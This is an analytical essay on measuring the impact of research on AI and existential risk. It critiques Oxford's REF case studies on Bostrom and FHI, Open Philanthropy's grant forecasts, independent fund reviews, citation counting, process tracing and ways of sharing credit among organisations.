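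The University of Oxford based one of its philosophy cases on *Superintelligence* and later research at FHI. It says the book reached more than seven million people. That number equals the views of one talk by Bostrom, 4.8 million on TED's website and 2.2 million on YouTube. Some people will have watched twice or stopped after a minute, and watching the talk is not the same as reading the book. To show that the book changed minds, Oxford quotes readers on social media and says dozens of people reported a change. One wrote that it made them "want to change fields" and work on controlling AI. The quotations show that the book persuaded some readers, but they don't show what share of its readers it persuaded.

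Oxford also says the book inspired a novelist. The rules count effects on culture as impact, but this one has no obvious bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

The claims about Parliament are more specific. In 2016 a House of Commons committee took evidence from Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI and later recommended a standing commission on AI. In November 2017 the government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had a similar purpose, but Oxford doesn't claim a link between the recommendation and the centre. A parliamentary group on AI quoted Allan Dafoe, also of FHI, as saying that AI was both a national and an international issue. The group then recommended looking at AI at both levels, though it might well have done so without his contribution.

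After Bostrom testified to a House of Lords committee in October 2017, the committee recommended more funding for PhD places in AI and machine learning. Oxford counts this as a success, but more PhD students in AI would not obviously make AI safer, since most of them would probably work on making it more capable. It is also unclear whether FHI was responsible for the recommendation. The committee reported in April 2018, but a government-commissioned review led by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti had proposed at least 200 more AI PhD places five days after Bostrom testified.

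The committee also recommended that universities and research councils require applicants for AI grants to show that they had considered possible misuse. This recommendation was closer to what FHI wanted. If funders had adopted it, some researchers might have changed their plans, but Oxford doesn't say whether any did.

Oxford supports its claim about company policies mostly by listing talks. Bostrom spoke at Google DeepMind, the Bank of England and elsewhere, and Oxford says that such contacts contributed to these institutions' emerging policies on ethical AI. Its best example is a 2020 report on how developers could prove that their systems are trustworthy. OpenAI promised to adopt several of the report's recommendations. Oxford describes FHI's contributors as "led by Miles Brundage", but its own staff list shows that Brundage left FHI in August 2018. By the time of the report he worked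 at OpenAI, which led the project. OpenAI was therefore promising to follow advice from its own employees and the FHI researchers who helped them.

The largest figure is $114,813,767, the total that Open Philanthropy had committed since 2015 to projects on risks from advanced AI. As evidence that Bostrom influenced the funder, Oxford cites Karnofsky's essay on why he changed his mind about AI and an email from a programme officer, who said Bostrom's work had directly informed the organisation's decisions. But Bostrom could have influenced the decision to enter the field without causing all the later spending. If there was an 80 per cent chance that Open Philanthropy would have spent the same money anyway, the expected amount due to Bostrom is about $23 million.

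The total also does not show whether the grants reduced the danger. It presumably includes the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017, about a quarter of the sum. Someone who thinks OpenAI sped up a dangerous technology would consider that grant harmful.

### The grades and the earlier case

The scores of individual cases are not public (MRC 2023), so outsiders cannot tell how the panel rated the AI case. The combined result for Oxford's philosophers was 43.8 per cent four-star, 25 per cent three-star, 18.7 per cent two-star and 12.5 per cent unclassified. They were required to submit eight cases, so the unclassified share represents one case. Oxford may have submitted only seven, or the panel may have found that one did not meet the rules. The AI case could have received any result from four stars to unclassified.

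Oxford had also submitted a case study on Bostrom's work, *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, for the 2014 exercise. The case study lists the organisations he had advised, including the US State Department's Global Futures Forum, the arms maker BAE Systems and the consultancy Booz Allen. It asserts that this advice had "a large impact on policy" but does not identify a government policy that changed. It also quotes closing remarks praising "the value of understanding risk" from a meeting of a US presidential bioethics commission at which speakers had cited Bostrom.

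The rest of the 2014 case is mainly about publicity. A BBC article had 1.2 million readers in a day, and the only written testimony is from a BBC correspondent. The strongest evidence is that the insurer Amlin contributed £900,000 to a joint project with FHI on systemic risk after taking Bostrom's advice. Amlin probably found the advice useful, since it spent its own money, but that money paid for more research at Oxford.

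Oxford's 2021 case is clearly better than its 2014 one. It gives paragraph numbers for the parliamentary recommendations and includes a donor's own account of why it changed course. REF's *Overview report by Main Panel D and Sub-panels 25 to 34* (2022) warns against comparing the two years' grades directly, and the 2014 grade also covered departments' strategies for achieving impact. That year the panel rated 60 per cent of the Oxford philosophers' impact submission four-star and none of it below two stars, which looks better than the 2021 result.

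### How Open Philanthropy judges its grants

Open Philanthropy has never expected most of its riskier grants to succeed. In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", Karnofsky argued that a few enormous successes can make up for many failures. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of much of the early research on the contraceptive pill.

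On this view, a failed grant is weak evidence that the funder chose badly, and only a long record can show whether it chooses well. Even that record may mislead, because if one in ten well-chosen grants is a hit, a set of twenty still has a 12 per cent chance of containing none. The effects of the Green Revolution could eventually be measured in harvests, but nobody can observe an extinction that a grant prevented. A funder in this field could therefore use hits-based giving to excuse almost any record, unless it also checks things it can observe sooner.

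A funder can observe who joins the field. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people it expected to do valuable work on the long-term future and asked what had helped them get there. Eli Rose published the results from 217 respondents the following year. Surveys like this can detect influence that doesn't show up in citation counts.

Open Philanthropy's survey has three weaknesses as a measure of impact. People are unreliable judges of what changed their lives ten years ago, and may credit a famous book over a friend's advice. Open Philanthropy also chose people who had stayed in the community and done well, so it probably missed anyone who found the community off-putting and left. Finally, the survey measures influence on careers, which are only a step towards reducing risk. An organisation that steered fifty talented people into research that turned out to be useless would still score very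 well.

Open Philanthropy's staff also make forecasts about grants before recommending them, such as a 70 per cent chance that the grantee will reach a certain milestone within a year. In 2022 Javier Prieto analysed 743 of these forecasts whose outcomes were known. The staff were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events they called 70 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time. But a forecaster who knows that half of all milestones are met can be perfectly calibrated by saying 50 per cent every time, without being able to tell good grants from bad ones.

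The Brier score, a stricter test, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Open Philanthropy's staff scored about 0.217, so they knew a little about which milestones grantees would reach.

Open Philanthropy's recorded forecasts make it harder for staff to claim afterwards that they saw a result coming, and most funders keep no such records. But the forecasts cover only what will happen if Open Philanthropy makes the grant, not what would happen otherwise or whether the milestone matters. A programme officer could correctly predict that a think tank would hire four people and publish six reports, but be wrong to think that the reports would make a pandemic less likely.

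In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy admitted that it had been too slow to expand its spending on technical AI safety. Donors rarely say this publicly. But Open Philanthropy was assessing how much it spent, and it assumed that the extra grants would have done good.

### Independent reviews

In 2021 Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and researcher, tried to put numbers on the value of several organisations concerned with the long-term future, including CSER, as charity evaluators do for malaria nets. He produced a list of questions he would have to answer first, but no ranking. To compare a parliamentary campaign with an online forum, he needed to convert both into a common unit, such as reduced risk, and he could not do this with any confidence.

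Sempere made more progress when he asked the narrower question of how grants from the Long-Term Future Fund had turned out. The fund makes mostly small grants, many of them to individuals. He looked up the results of its grants from 2018 and 2019 and compared them with what one could have expected at the time. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
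|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information to judge | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 17 grants the evaluator could judge, 11 did at least as well as expected, which is a good record for a fund that takes chances on unknown people. The figure could overstate the fund's success, because people whose projects fail have less reason to write about them. Some of the six grants he could not judge, which received 36 per cent of the money, may be unreported failures.

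Sempere could criticise the fund more freely than its managers could, though he worked in the same small community as many of the grantees. He judged whether grantees did what they set out to do, so one who planned three papers and wrote four would count as a success even if nobody used the papers.

### Asking users and counting citations

Researchers who study impact can ask the intended users of the research. This is better than asking its authors, as Landry and colleagues did, but an official may not remember where an idea came from, or may thank a researcher out of politeness. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises many of the same donors, has surveyed its users about whether its work changed their decisions. It would learn more if users wrote down their intended decision before reading a report and again afterwards. Some would change their plans for other reasons in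 the meantime, but they would not have to recall what they used to think.

Citations are easier to collect. Overton, a commercial database, gathers documents from governments, international organisations and think tanks and finds the research they cite. These searches can find uses that researchers didn't know about, including in countries where they have no contacts. Rios Rojas and colleagues list citations in government reports among the indicators Cambridge recommends to its researchers. The list also includes "engagement with campaign and pressure groups", which is something researchers do rather than an effect of their research.

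Policy citations are as hard to interpret as academic ones. The University of Cambridge, for example, lists two official uses of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in footnote 9 of the Lords report on AI and footnote 3 of a paper from a partnership led by two American security agencies. Footnotes so early in a document probably support background remarks rather than recommendations, but the policy database Overton would count them like any other. The count also depends on which documents the database holds. If it includes think tank papers, a think tank can raise its total by publishing ten that cite its own earlier work, even if no official reads them.

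### Process tracing

Political scientists use *process tracing* to explain single events. The researcher lists the steps by which a study could have led to a decision. For each step, she works out what evidence she would expect to find if it happened and what she would expect if something else was responsible, then looks for both.

Some traces must exist if the explanation is true. The explanation fails if they are absent, but finding them proves little. Stephen Van Evera called this a *hoop test*, because the explanation must pass through the hoop to remain a candidate. Other traces would be very surprising unless the explanation were true. Such a trace is a *smoking gun*, but an explanation can be correct without one.

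The Lords' recommendation on PhD places is one example. If FHI was responsible, someone from FHI must have argued for more places, in the written evidence or in Bostrom's testimony. Anyone can run this hoop test by reading the published evidence. The claim also requires that the committee took the idea from FHI. If a draft from before October 2017 already included the recommendation, FHI can at most have confirmed the committee's view. A smoking gun would be a note from the committee's clerk saying that FHI's argument led them to add the paragraph. The researcher should test the rival explanation just as thoroughly, by checking whether the committee cited the Hall and Pesenti review at the same point.

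Oxford's claim about Open Philanthropy is much better supported. It passes a hoop test, because the book came out before the funder made AI a priority. Karnofsky's essay on changing his mind is close to a smoking gun, since he probably wouldn't have credited the book if it had made no difference to him.

Governments keep many drafts secret, and officials often settle things in conversation, so a report may have influenced a policy without leaving a public record. Process tracing also can't measure the size of an effect. It may establish that a report was one of the causes of a law (*contribution*), but not that the report deserves 30 per cent of the credit (*attribution*), or how likely the law was without it. A funder choosing between two grants needs to know that probability.

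### A worked example

Suppose a foundation gives a think tank $1 million to campaign for a safety rule. With the grant, the government has a 12 per cent chance of adopting the rule. Without it, the chance is 10 per cent. The rule would lower the probability of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. The grant's expected effect is the change in the chance of adoption multiplied by the effect of the rule:

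(0.12 − 0.10) × 1/100,000 = 2 in 10 million

With eight billion people alive, this is equivalent to saving 1,600 lives, at about $625 each, without counting future generations. If the chance without the grant was really 11.8 per cent, perhaps because a minister already liked the idea, the expected effect falls tenfold, to 2 in 100 million, and the cost of saving a life rises to $6,250. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for a few thousand dollars. The grant looks much cheaper than that on the first assumption, but on the second the foundation could do more good by buying malaria nets.

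No one can tell from a single campaign whether the chance was 10 or 11.8 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting the difference between 12 and 10 per cent would take about 3,800 similar campaigns with a grant and as many without. Detecting the difference between 12 and 11.8 per cent would take about 410,000 of each. The assumption that the rule cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000 is even harder to check and could also easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

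Even if the government adopts the rule, that does not settle the matter. If the grant could only have helped, the chance that it made the difference is 2 in 12, or one in six, on the first assumption and one in sixty on the second. In both cases, the think tank could truthfully tell the foundation that it campaigned for the rule and the government adopted it.

### Shared credit

If three organisations campaigned for the rule and it needed all three to pass, each can truthfully claim to have made the whole difference. Adding their claims together gives three rules instead of one. If two groups lobbied the same minister and either alone would have persuaded her, then by this test neither made any difference, even though she would not have acted without any lobbying.

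Sempere has recommended one solution, the *Shapley value* from game theory. Each group's share of the credit is the average of what it adds when the groups join one at a time, taken over every possible order. The three indispensable organisations would get a third of the credit each, and the two interchangeable ones half each. The shares always add up to the total, so no credit is counted twice. But a donor deciding whether to fund a second group that only duplicates the first should still consider that the extra money would change nothing.

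The REF allows several universities to claim the same impact if each made a distinct and material contribution. Oxford and Cambridge both included *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in their 2021 cases. Neither broke the rules, but adding up the achievements in the two cases counts some of them twice.

### Harm

Suppose the think tank's campaign also has a 1 per cent chance of backfiring, for instance by drawing attention to a weakness that a terrorist then exploits. If backfiring would raise the risk of extinction by 1 in 50,000, the expected harm is 2 in 10 million, which cancels the benefit on the more favourable assumption. Yet in 99 out of 100 cases the campaign would not backfire, and the foundation would see no reason to mention the risk.

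Bostrom studied this danger in a 2011 article, where he called it an *information hazard*, a risk that comes from spreading information that could cause or enable harm. Oxford cited the article in its 2014 case as part of the research behind his impact. Oxford did not discuss in either of its cases whether FHI's own publicity might have done harm, for example by attracting people to AI development.

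Harm is also hard to detect with the other methods. A survey of people who joined the field won't reach many of the people the field alienated, and Overton's data don't show whether a policy that cites a report made things worse. Forecasts could help if programme officers had to estimate the chance of specific bad outcomes as well as the chance of reaching milestones, and someone later checked both sets of estimates.

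### Allied witnesses

Much of the evidence comes from people with reason to be generous. Cambridge relied on testimony from the parliamentary group it had helped to create. To support its claim that the malicious-use report changed how companies publish research, it cited a witness at the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed coalition that had worked with CSER on the subject. It cited no one from OpenAI. In Oxford's case, the DeepMind researcher who praised the work was a co-author, and the praise appeared in a press release on FHI's own website. Open Philanthropy was a major donor to FHI, so its programme officer was also vouching for his employer's decision to fund it.

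These people often know more than anyone else about what happened, and they may all be right, but they might have said much the same if the research had made little difference. Suppose an ally would praise a report 95 per cent of the time if it had mattered and 80 per cent of the time if it hadn't. Someone who initially thought the chances were even should be only 54 per cent confident that the report mattered after hearing the ally's praise. If a neutral official would credit the report 40 per cent of the time if it had mattered and 5 per cent of the time if it hadn't, her testimony alone should raise confidence from even chances to 89 per cent.

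Opponents of a policy are not always more reliable than its supporters about who influenced it, because they may exaggerate the influence of the donors behind it to make it look illegitimate. A note that a civil servant wrote at the time to explain why a paragraph changed would be more trustworthy than either account, since the civil servant had no reason to think that anyone would use it to measure impact.
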